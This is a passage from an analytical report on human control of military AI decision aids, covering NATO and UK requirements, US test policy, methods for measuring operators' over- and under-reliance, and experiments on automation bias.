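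An equipment contract covers the second row of the table, much of the third and perhaps some of the fourth. The armed forces are responsible for the rest, most of which happens after the contractor's work has ended. The US directive's clauses on training and doctrine cover some of this, but the directive contains much less about the debrief.

HFM-330 identifies 17 methods for securing control across these stages, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness (how well a person understands what is going on) and training for organizations, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The group says that no universal solution exists and hopes the methods will be a basis for further research. A method's inclusion is therefore not proof to a buyer that it works.

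### The draft requirements

The group drafted nine example requirements around the six dimensions. Worded with "shall", they are the part of the work closest to a contract, and Boardman and McNeish present them as a way to drive both design and acceptance testing. One requires the system to give trained users enough time to understand the situation and the system's state, predict what the system will do, decide what to do and act.

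Seven of the nine contain placeholders, such as "sufficient time" and "sufficiently accurate", that each project must replace with measurable criteria based on its own analysis. The paper defines a requirement as unambiguous and testable or measurable, so these seven do not yet meet its definition. They are still an improvement on "appropriate", because a program office will find it harder to avoid the subject with seven specific placeholders to replace than with a single general phrase.

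To fill in the blank for time, the office would have to think about workload. Say an officer needs 50 seconds to go through all the steps for one contact, and has 60 seconds before it is too late to act. The officer can manage one contact at a time, but if two arrive together, only ten seconds are left for the second, and control over it is nominal. A requirement for "60 seconds per contact" would be nearly meaningless unless it also specified how many contacts can arrive at once. In some cases, such as when a missile is 40 seconds away, no design can provide the time. The program would then have to detect the missile sooner, speed up the checking or rely on prior control.

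Two of the nine requirements are more concrete. One requires that trained users be able to constrain the system's effects, for example by time, area or permitted action. An inspector could check this quickly, but it suits a weapon better than a decision aid, whose effects come about through the people it advises. The other requires suitable training environments in which personnel can learn the system's behavior and limits. "Suitable" is as vague as "sufficient", but the requirement at least obliges someone to provide a training environment, such as a simulator.

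The example requirement on understanding the system mentions only an understanding of the system's state, while the dimension it comes from covers the accuracy of information and the rationale for recommendations. This leaves the same gap as the US directive. A program buying a decision aid should add accuracy and rationale to the requirement.

Testing the requirements one at a time also doesn't show how often officers meet all of them at once. A program might accept 90% as good enough for each of the six dimensions, so that officers have enough time in 90% of engagements, understand the situation in 90%, and so on. If the shortfalls are independent of each other, officers will have all six in only about 53% of engagements (0.9^6). If the shortfalls always occur together, the figure is 90%, and if no two ever occur together, it is 40%. The real figure might be towards the upper end, because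 a rushed officer probably also understands less. The program would have to measure all six in the same trial to find the real figure.

Boardman and McNeish claim only that the examples support a system technically capable of allowing human control, and they note that many of the acceptance tests would need users in a live or simulated setting. The requirements also assume an "appropriately trained" person. If the officers in a trial do badly, the contractor can argue that they had too little training, unless the contract specifies their training in advance.

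### Trust, automation bias and workload

The NATO work covers the three problems unevenly. On trust calibration, Boardman and McNeish say that an interface should let users understand the system's state and behavior and build a mental model of it, so that they can calibrate their trust. This account is sensible, but the word "trust" does not appear in any of the nine example requirements. The closest requirement is for enough information to predict the system's behavior in the context of the situation and environment. For an aid that labels aircraft, this could mean predicting when the label will be wrong, as the officer in the worked example needed to do, but a program would have to specify that.

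The NATO research covers workload under the time dimension and in the warning about supervising too many systems. This is better than telling designers to reduce effort, as the US standards mostly do, because the officer also needs time to understand and decide.

Automation bias is the weak point of the six dimensions, and Boardman and McNeish never mention it by name. Nominal control comes close, but it describes a person who lacks time, understanding or power. Skitka's students were free and able to reject the aid's wrong prompts, and they still followed most of them. They may have been short of time, so perhaps they did not fully have all six dimensions. Even so, the dimensions describe only what a person is able to do, and automation bias is largely a failure to do it. A program that relied on the six dimensions alone could give its officers every opportunity to catch errors without ever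 counting how many they caught.

### The Amsterdam symposium

The HFM-377 symposium, attended by about 180 people from 28 countries, covered information warfare, which includes influence operations and the use of data to coordinate military action. *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, NATO STO's summary of the symposium, contrasts the fear of "killer robots" with what it considers the real problems, the speed and complexity of modern war. It says that human control has become essential to interpreting data, so the question of control arises before the decision to fire. By the time a commander sees a recommended target, software may already have selected which reports to show, combine or leave out.

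According to the summary, technology is changing much faster than societies and people can adapt, and the panel should act so that human factors, the researchers' own field, does not become "the first victim of speed (again)". The summary does not identify the earlier occasions. Patriot would be a reasonable candidate, since MANPRINT came too late to influence its original design.

This view comes from specialists whose own work would be cut first, and a symposium summary does not measure how often programs cut it. Still, it is easy to see why a program might. A trial in which trained crews deal with realistic wrong recommendations takes months to arrange, may delay delivery, and can be dropped without causing a visible failure. The symposium proposed testing AI systems repeatedly in the settings where people will use them, and having users, engineers and scientists work together from the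 start, which would reduce the delay somewhat.

NATO STO also called for robust ways to evaluate meaningful human control. After years of work on definitions, the field still had no agreed way to tell whether a system meets them. A paper from the symposium, *Team Metrics* (2024), calls for distributed measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness for teams of people who jointly control several drones, because existing ways of assessing control don't suit these teams.

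Measuring a team gives a different answer from measuring its members, because individual tests cannot show whether members judge independently or follow one another. For example, two officers who must both approve a recommendation might each accept 65% of wrong ones when working alone. If they judge independently, about 42% of wrong recommendations will get past both. If the second officer simply goes along with the first, the figure stays at 65% and the second check adds nothing.

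### Legal weight and the British rules

None of this research binds a government or a contractor. A review of STO's AI research from 2010 to 2021, which NATO published in 2022, carries a disclaimer that it is not the alliance's official position. Boardman and McNeish also state that their paper does not represent the views or policy of the UK Ministry of Defence. Their examples use the word "shall", but that wording is not binding unless someone copies it into a contract.

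The allies could give the content more weight through a NATO standardization agreement, and each country could do so through its own rules. Boardman and McNeish mention no such agreement. They say that countries at the UN have yet to agree on a definition of human control for autonomous weapons or any other military AI, so a detailed common rule would be hard to negotiate. A single program office has an easier job because it needs only its contractor's agreement.

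British policy is closer to the NATO research than American policy is. In a 2022 document that Boardman and McNeish quote, the Ministry of Defence opposes AI weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". For AI in defense more generally, it says the level of control will vary, but the ability to exercise human judgment over a system's outcomes is essential. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate", but the British wording adds the whole lifecycle, which reflects the same thinking as HFM-330's six stages.

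The policy also requires a "clear and consistent articulation" of how people exercise control, and of the nature and limits of that control. This applies to decision aids as well as weapons. Unlike the US directive, the policy therefore requires a written account of the limits of control. For the aid in the earlier workload example, an accurate account would state that at least a third of the labels would go unchecked.

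In the passages that Boardman and McNeish quote, the policy does not mention trust calibration, automation bias or workload. It states the ministry's approach and, like Directive 3000.09, applies to suppliers only through other documents. In the UK these are chiefly Defence Standard 00-251 and JSP 936, along with the terms of the project's contract.

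## Measuring trust, reliance and workload in tests, 2018 to 2026

HFM-330's draft requirements use words like "sufficient", which each project has to replace with numbers. To do that for reliance, a tester has to find out how often officers accept the aid's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones. The usual instruments record how much people say they trust a system or how hard they say they worked, so they don't measure either rate. A direct test has to show officers more wrong recommendations than an ordinary trial is likely to produce.

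### MITRE's requirements for calibrated trust

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, produced the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). The guide turns published research into general requirements under ten themes, and each program is meant to tailor those requirements. McDermott and colleagues wrote it because they thought developers rarely used the existing research when they designed operational systems.

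One theme is calibrated trust, which has 11 requirements, all worded with "shall". The most useful requires the automation to show in which contexts users can rely on it, in which they need to watch it more closely and in which its performance is unacceptable. The officer in the worked example needed this information. Other requirements cover false alarms, the certainty and age of information, and access to its sources.

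All 11 requirements describe the machine. A tester could check most of them by looking at the screen, without an officer using the aid, and an aid could meet them even if its users accepted two-thirds of its wrong answers. One requirement mentions over-reliance, but it is for the automation to adapt to each person's "cognitive need", which gives a tester little to inspect. Under a separate section, designers "should" recognize the threat of over-reliance and understand when it could arise.

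The guide also has a form on which users rate a system's help in calibrating trust as high, medium or low. Its example of good help is a targeting system that displays a notice saying it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water. Suppose one patch of sea in ten contains a target and the system never gives a false alarm. If the screen shows nothing, there is still about a 2.4% chance that a target is there, compared with about 0.1% if the miss rate were 1%. An officer who understood the notice would therefore search apparently empty sea by other means. The form records whether users found the notice helpful, but a tester would have to watch them to learn whether they searched.

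The guide's interview questions are more useful to a tester than the form. McDermott and her co-authors recommend interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role, and one of the questions is about conditions in which the system typically gives unreliable information. Patriot's testers knew of such conditions before 2003. A tester could use the interviewees' answers to decide which kinds of error to include in a trial.

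### The 2024 test frameworks

In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced four frameworks for testing AI, covering the model alone, human-systems integration (HSI), the model's integration into a larger system, and operational use (CDAO, 2024). The HSI framework, dated April 2024, lists 13 concepts to consider in a test strategy, including calibrated trust. It calls for an explicit function allocation and advises testers to combine observed behavior with surveys and interviews. It states that it is not binding.

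The function allocation tells a tester what counts as a mistake. Suppose an aid labels an airliner hostile and the officer approves the label, but nobody compares it with the aircraft's altitude. Without the allocation, the tester can record a wrong outcome but can't tell whether the officer failed to do an assigned check or the designers never assigned it.

The advice to combine methods is also sound. Behavior shows that an officer accepted a wrong label, and a survey can measure how much the officer trusted the aid. An interview may help answer the question Skitka left open, which here is whether the officer never looked at the altitude or saw it and discounted it. But people often misremember what they looked at, so a recording of the officer's eye movements or of which windows they opened would be better evidence than an interview alone.

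Calibrated trust only partly accounts for automation bias. The students in Skitka's study underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong prompts, so a test strategy has to count how often people show automation bias, regardless of how much they say they trust the aid.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies this advice to developmental testing, which happens while a system is still being built. It includes a table of recommended actions for the HSI concepts and lists calibrated trust among the areas to test to avoid costly rework. It warns that AI models can react to small changes in their input and that developers change the models often, so results from one test may not generalize. The same caution applies to results on reliance.

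### What trust surveys miss

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a survey that measures trust. Respondents rate how well they understand the system on four of the survey's nine items and how well it performs on the other five. The split is sensible because someone can think highly of a system without knowing its limits. The survey takes a minute or two and had some initial validation with military-affiliated users, so it is an obvious choice for a test team with little time.

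Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, checked whether TOAST scores match what people do. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of full bullet cartridges and empty casings. An automated assistant named Helper was right 90% of the time for about half the participants and 60% for the rest. Participants first chose whether to use Helper for each picture, then for groups of four, with different penalties for mistakes. At the end, their reliance did not correlate with their TOAST scores.

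The Institute was testing its own survey in a study for the Pentagon's operational test office, so the result is more telling than criticism from a rival. But participants did a simple online task for a dollar plus small bonuses, and soldiers with more at stake might answer and act more consistently. The study also measured how often people chose to use Helper, whether or not Helper was right, so even a survey that predicted this perfectly wouldn't show whether people could tell Helper's good answers from its bad ones.

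Porter and Fealing nevertheless recommend wide use of TOAST to predict whether users will accept new systems. Acceptance is worth predicting because soldiers may switch off an aid they dislike. But it does not show whether they will catch the aid's errors, and a high score could indicate misplaced trust if the aid is unreliable.

In the same study, people took an average of about 15 trials to settle into a steady level of reliance, so a tester who starts counting at the first trial will partly measure how people learn. The penalty for a mistake accounted for 78.3% of the variation in the average share of people who chose to do a group of pictures by hand. If stakes affect reliance that strongly, a relaxed classroom test may give a poor estimate of what officers will do on watch.

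In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined whether a popular questionnaire published in 2000 biases people's answers.

The Army has tried to measure trust in conditions closer to real use. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected trust measures from more than 80 soldiers in settings from table-top exercises to mock battles (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*). Their work was part of a Pentagon center for measuring calibrated trust, which started in 2023. They also created a survey for AI weapon systems. They recorded soldiers using real equipment in a live exercise, then built a virtual experiment with the same terrain and controllers. A virtual copy is good for testing reliance because the experimenter knows the true identity of every target and can make the aid give a wrong answer without endangering anyone.

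### What workload scores miss

The standard workload survey is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The original method weights the six ratings by their importance to the person, but many researchers average them without weights.

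A low workload score can result from a good design or from an officer who has stopped checking the aid. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and a low performance score means that the person thinks they did well.

| | Officer who checks each label | Officer who approves every label |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 20 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 75 | 15 |
| Effort | 70 | 15 |
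| Frustration | 40 | 10 |
| Performance, as the officer sees it | 30 | 20 |
| **Average** | **51** | **15** |

A program that judged interfaces on workload alone would choose the one the second officer used. The performance rating doesn't correct this, because an officer who never notices the aid's errors has no reason to give a poor rating. Testers should therefore compare workload scores between designs only when officers catch about the same share of errors with each.

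The survey also reduces a whole session to one set of ratings. An officer who has 50 quiet minutes and ten overwhelming ones may report moderate workload, even though the errors that matter probably happen in those ten minutes. Testers could collect ratings straight after each busy period, or add a simple second task, such as answering a radio call. Slower answers would show when the officer has no attention to spare. Testers would still need to count how many wrong recommendations the officer accepts during the busy period.

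### Two reliance rates

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates are both conditional probabilities. Each is the chance of a response given whether the aid was right:

*o* = P(user accepts | aid is wrong)

*u* = P(user rejects | aid is right)

The condition matters because the overall acceptance rate, which software can log automatically, reveals very little. If the aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases, users accept its advice at this rate:

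acceptance rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *u*) + *e* × *o*

Suppose the aid is wrong 5% of the time and officers accept 94.1% of its recommendations. They might be rejecting 80% of its wrong recommendations and 2% of its right ones, or none of its wrong recommendations and about 6.2% of its right ones. The log shows the same acceptance rate in both cases, so the tester has to know which recommendations were wrong to tell them apart.

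The tester also needs rules for responses that are neither "accept" nor "reject", such as asking for more information or passing the contact to someone else. These may be the best responses to a doubtful label, but they take time, so a third category with a time limit would be fairer than counting them as either. If the aid fails to flag an event, the tester has to record whether the officer noticed it anyway. Events the officer missed need to be counted separately from wrongly accepted recommendations, as in Skitka's study, because an interface might reduce one kind of error and not the other.

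An officer who accepts a wrong label from the aid might have made the same mistake alone, because some contacts are hard to identify. If officers with the aid accept 45% of its wrong labels, and a comparable group without it mislabels 20% of the same contacts in the same way, the aid accounts for about 25 percentage points. The 45% is the right figure for deciding whether the officer and the aid together are safe enough, but the 25-point difference is a better guide to how much the interface needs to change.

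Both rates need limits. An officer who rejects everything has an over-reliance rate of zero and would make the aid useless.

### How many wrong recommendations a test needs

Say a program wants to show with 95% confidence that over-reliance is below 10%. The cheapest test allows no failures at all. If the true rate were 10%, the chance that officers would reject all of *n* wrong recommendations would be 0.9 to the power *n*, assuming that each response is independent. The tester needs that chance to be 5% or less:

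0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Officers must see 29 wrong recommendations and accept none of them. If they accept even one, the program needs a bigger sample to support the same claim. The program must set the sample size and the number of failures allowed before the trial starts, because otherwise it could keep adding cases until the result looked good.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. The table's last column shows how often officers would pass if their true over-reliance rate were 5%, half the limit.

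| Wrong recommendations officers may accept | Wrong recommendations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |

Officers who comfortably met the limit would fail the smallest test about three-quarters of the time, so a contractor whose payment depended on the result would have good reason to object. The larger tests are fairer to the contractor but cost more, and even with 103 wrong recommendations, a system that is good enough has a 41% chance of failing. A program could instead accept lower confidence or set a looser limit, as long as it states that choice.

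Waiting for errors to happen naturally takes a long time. If the aid errs in 5% of cases, officers will see 29 wrong recommendations in about 580 cases on average. Because the number of errors varies by chance, a tester who wanted to be 95% sure of getting at least 29 would need roughly 770 cases. At the 90 seconds per check used in the earlier workload example, 580 cases would take one officer 14.5 hours. A more accurate aid would take longer to test, since an error rate of 1% raises the average to 2,900 cases.

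Testers have to plant errors in the aid's recommendations to measure over-reliance. Making a large share of them wrong is easiest, but officers who see the aid fail every third time will soon stop believing it. Their over-reliance rate will be low in the trial but may rise once they use an aid that is usually right. By contrast, students in Skitka's study kept following an aid that failed on 12% of events.

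The tester could get round this by using more officers. Each of 29 officers could be given 20 cases, with one error planted at random among them. The aid would still be wrong 5% of the time, and the trial would yield exactly 29 wrong recommendations and 551 right ones, more than enough to estimate under-reliance. Each officer would need only half an hour, or a little under an hour with about 15 practice cases beforehand to let their reliance settle.

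The planted errors have to resemble the ones the aid makes. If the tester plants a label no trained officer would believe, such as a fighter moving at walking pace, the tester learns nothing when officers reject it. The aid's own record of mistakes, especially on unfamiliar cases, is a better source. Officers also shouldn't know how many errors to expect, since telling them that exactly one label in 20 is wrong would make them search for that one.

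### Repeated trials by the same person

The calculation assumes that each response is independent, but an officer who accepts one wrong label is probably more likely to accept the next. This effect can be strong. In Skitka's study, 23.1% of the students followed all six wrong prompts, whereas about 8% would have done so if their responses had been independent, with the same 65% chance of following each one.

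Statisticians often adjust for this by estimating an effective sample size. If each person sees *m* wrong recommendations and the correlation between one person's responses is *r*, then approximately:

effective sample = total wrong recommendations ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose a program has only five officers and shows each one six wrong recommendations, 30 in total. If the correlation between each officer's responses is 0.3, the effective sample is 12. If the officers reject all 30, the program can claim with 95% confidence only that over-reliance is below about 22%. With perfect correlation, the effective sample would be five and the limit about 45%. The program won't know the correlation in advance, so it should either use more people or assume a cautious value.

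Repeating the same error across people causes a similar problem, so a good trial varies both the people and the errors. If all 29 officers see the same mislabeled airliner and reject the label, the tester learns how officers handle that error but little about how they would handle the aid's other mistakes.

An average over-reliance rate can also hide differences between officers. A rate of 10% might mean that every officer misses one error in ten, or that one officer in ten accepts everything. More training for everyone might help in the first case, but the second requires finding the officers who accept everything. The design with one error per officer can't distinguish between the two cases, so a program that needs to measure individual differences has to show at least some officers several errors, which makes the trial longer.

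The result applies only to the conditions in the trial. A program needs enough wrong recommendations in each condition to claim less than 10% over-reliance both on a quiet watch and during an attack. Combining 15 from a quiet watch with 14 from an attack would give the right total but wouldn't support the claim for either condition.

### Human Readiness Levels

The department also has a scale for reporting whether a system is ready for its users. On 1 August 2025 it announced that it had adopted a 2021 standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society that defines nine Human Readiness Levels. The Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) presents them as a counterpart to the nine Technology Readiness Levels, which engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. A program should advance along both scales at about the same pace. Chris DeLuca,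 the department's director of specialty engineering, said the department previously had no way to quantify the maturity of HSI in its acquisition programs.

The second column below paraphrases the nine levels. The third illustrates how a program could add reliance to each level, though the standard's definitions do not require this.

| Level | What the program has done | What it could add for a decision aid |
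|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles of human performance | Review research on automation bias |
| 2 | Defined human-centered concepts and guidelines | List the conditions in which users might over-rely on the aid |
| 3 | Established requirements to support human performance | Set limits for *o* and *u* |
| 4 | Completed modeling, tests of parts of the task and comparisons of designs | Compare interfaces using a few planted errors |
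| 5 | Evaluated prototypes with people in simulations of parts of the mission | Estimate how much officers differ from one another |
| 6 | Demonstrated the mature design in a realistic simulation or real setting | Plant errors while officers are busy |
| 7 | Tested and verified the design in an operational setting with representative users | Run the full sample |
| 8 | Tested, validated and approved the whole human-system performance in mission operations | Confirm both limits with the finished software |
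| 9 | Used the system successfully in operations while monitoring human performance | Compare accepted recommendations with what the targets turned out to be |

None of the nine definitions mentions reliance, trust or a machine that gives wrong answers. Levels 5 to 8 call for people to use the system, so they are natural places to test reliance. A program could still reach level 7 with trials in which the aid was almost always right, unless the program's requirements mentioned errors. If they did, the scale would help, because a manager who claimed level 7 would need evidence that officers had met the limits in those requirements.

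The examples in the department's announcement are mostly about ease of use. It mentions weight, layout and form, and quotes Pamela Savage-Knepshield, who leads HSI for an Army artillery software office, on making systems simple enough that soldiers have less to remember. Soldiers under fire need simple software, but an officer approving targets may need a screen with more than an approval button to see why a recommendation is wrong.

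The scale also suits hardware, such as a radio that keeps its layout after testing, better than software that changes every few weeks. An aid that was at level 8 in March might have a retrained model in April. A sensible program would repeat the reliance test before claiming the same level for the new version.

### What operational testers must do

Operational testing has typical users try a system under realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. In a webinar for defense engineers, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored information center, explained that Department of Defense instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks explain how to meet those requirements. Most of the detailed advice on calibrated trust is in the guidebooks. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) deals with removing or greatly reducing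 the role of human operators, so it is less relevant to an aid that leaves the decision to an officer.

The main binding document is *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Department of Defense put into effect on 9 December 2024. It requires a program's test strategy to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must also evaluate how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when the system is outside the conditions in which it is expected to perform well. They must also evaluate whether the user can "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors".

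That last item is a tester's best justification for planting errors. A wrong label is an unexpected behavior, at least if the developers intended the aid to identify that kind of aircraft correctly, and an officer who accepts the label has failed to recognize that behavior. The manual sets no pass mark and doesn't require an over-reliance rate, so a test team could comply by asking five officers to describe how they would respond to a malfunction.

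Two neighboring items are weaker. Under one, testers evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", which a team could satisfy with a trust survey. Confidence is desirable only when the system deserves it, and officers who have just learned of a serious weakness should have less. The other item includes workload but defines it as how much work the system can handle. An aid that processed 10,000 contacts an hour would score very well even if its officer could check only 40. Testers could still assess human workload under a separate passage that calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

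The manual's rules on data would help with the sample-size problem. They require testers to have an independent set of test cases that the developers never see, including new examples unlike the training data and possibly erroneous inputs. The set is meant for testing the model, but the model's errors on it would also give testers realistic mistakes to show officers with little extra work. This would link the test of the aid to the test of the people using it, which teams might otherwise run separately.

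The manual also deals with change after delivery better than most human-factors standards. Program managers must set criteria for when a fielded system needs more testing, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes to the design or environment. A program could make retraining the model one of those criteria and require a new reliance test each time. Testers probably could not keep up if the model changed every month, especially as the operational test office faces deep budget cuts. A smaller repeat test focused on newly discovered errors might be realistic.

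The manual's largest gap is that it does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these technologies mature. The manual still instructs testers to account for "hallucinations", although the problem is mainly associated with the models it excludes. Its glossary defines hallucinations as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. The developmental guidebook also leaves the testing of generative AI to future releases.

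A language-model aid is still subject to some operational testing. According to the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* page, the parent instruction covers systems and services that the department buys through its acquisition system or by other routes. But the AI-specific duties to plan for human-machine teaming and evaluate whether users recognize unexpected behavior come from the manual. A program office that buys a language model to summarize intelligence or recommend targets would take on those duties only by choice, even though the model's fluent mistakes may be among the hardest for an officer to catch.

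## Experiments on whether design changes reliance, 2004 to 2026

A program can require a screen that shows an aid's reasoning or confidence, but the screen protects an officer's judgment only if it leads the officer to accept wrong advice less often. Experiments since the early 2000s give some support for showing an aid's reasoning. But the evidence comes mostly from students and members of the public, and recent Air Force trials with serving personnel have mainly measured how fast they work.

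### The Tomahawk retargeting aid

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, such as an air defense launcher that had just started transmitting, a controller would have to choose which missile to divert. An experiment from about 2004, reported in Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether the computer should recommend a missile.

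Sixty-four undergraduates trained for about an hour and a half, then each made two decisions using printed tables of missiles and targets. One of the two tables also showed a circle beside each of three candidate missiles, and a darker circle meant that the computer rated the missile a better fit. For half the students, the scenario included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

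The students decided significantly faster with the computer's ratings (p < 0.001), but they were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.222). They also made more mistakes when the top-rated missile was the wrong one (p = 0.024). This last result is less certain than the others because the students who got the wrong recommendation also had extra intelligence to weigh, so they may have had a harder problem. Cummings and Guerlain also analyzed it with a statistical test meant for paired answers from the same person, although each student apparently saw only one set of ratings.

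Cummings and Guerlain left the ratings out of the next prototype. The computer would still search for missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, and the controller would choose among them without advice. The search follows fixed rules, so a computer can do it well, but the choice might depend on something the computer doesn't know, such as a tip that another target is about to appear. They also cite a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with an aid did better than pilots without one when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong.

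Leaving out the recommendation slows the controller somewhat, and the controller still depends on the computer. If the search wrongly omits a suitable missile, the controller may never learn that it was available. Other experiments have found complacency and automation bias however much of the task the aid performed, so having the aid do less does not guarantee that operators will avoid these problems.

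### Showing the agent's reasoning

Research sponsored by the US Army explored a milder remedy called transparency, which keeps the recommendation but shows the operator more of the basis for it. Mercado and colleagues tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants played the operator of several unmanned vehicles, and an AI agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. They did eight missions with each of three screens, which differed in how much of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty they showed. The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent.

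Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the screen showed more information. They took no longer, and neither their reported workload nor an objective measure of it rose. Previous research had found that transparency required more time and effort, so the result was encouraging for anyone hoping to make transparency a requirement.

The improvement in performance is better evidence than the rise in trust, because a screen could make people trust the agent more without helping them spot its errors. The agent was wrong 37.5% of the time, so it didn't deserve much trust. An operator who always took its first plan would have been right on 15 of the 24 missions (62.5%). To do better, operators had to reject some of the wrong plans.

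Such a high error rate also limits what a buyer can learn from the experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Participants who saw the agent fail on three missions in eight had good reason to read the extra information, but officers may stop reading it once their aid has been right for a month.

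Showing uncertainty had mixed effects. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which operators trusted agents more as transparency increased, but adding uncertainty did not raise their trust further. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested a similar interface. When it showed uncertainty, people performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface, but they seemed to consider it less usable. A program that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore drop a feature that improved performance.

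Experiments on showing operators an agent's reasoning have also had mixed results. In one, operators were less complacent when they could see the reasoning, but more complacent when the screen also included information that made the situation ambiguous. In a second, operators had more information about their surroundings, and seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference to complacency. A clause such as "the aid shall explain its recommendations" would permit both the display that reduced complacency and the one that increased it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they prompt people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

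### Knowledge of AI and skill at the task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, journal version 2024), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied users rather than display design. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had ten or seven seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

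People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. Changing an answer may correct a mistake or introduce one, so these rates measure reliance on the AI, not the harm it caused. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in other ways, since knowledge of AI wasn't randomly assigned.

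Skill at the task mattered about as much. Respondents who got all five practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right changed them more than 25% of the time.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and AI background.

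Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may account for the difference, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. The groups differed in other ways too. The members of the public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They were also much worse at identifying aircraft. During practice they were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while cadets were right 77% of the time.

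People who are guessing have no strong reason to prefer their own answer to the computer's. The public's higher switching rate may therefore come largely from not knowing the aircraft rather than from attitudes to AI. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. If skill is the explanation, an armed force might protect its officers better by keeping them skilled at the task without the aid than by teaching them how AI works.

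Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, but the trust questionnaire again did not detect the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, cadets averaged 0.61 for trust in AI and the public averaged 0.59.

### How the cadet study counts errors

The 8.3% figure is not comparable to the 65% over-reliance rate among Skitka's students, because Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the person switched to it. A cadet who first picked a wrong answer and then saw the AI recommend the same one was therefore not counted as following the advice.

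The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. If cadets were right 77% of the time at first, wrong advice would have matched their own mistake in the other 23% of cases. With the 8% who switched, about 31% of the AI's wrong recommendations would have become the cadet's final answer. The equivalent for the public is 48% plus 18%, or 66%. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft.

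A contract that set a 10% limit would therefore have to specify whether the limit applied to every wrong recommendation that became the final answer or only to those that changed the officer's mind. The cadets would meet the limit only under the second definition.

The study's figures for rejecting good advice need even more care. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever made cadets resist bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. But the cadet figure is based on 516 trials, close to the number expected if it covered all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). It therefore seems to include trials where the cadet's first answer was already right and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept that answer would be counted as having rejected the advice.

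About half of the 516 trials, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the study reports 229 rejections. That would mean cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe because they could usually identify the aircraft themselves. A program can probably learn little about under-reliance from this study.

### Labels that say how good the aid is

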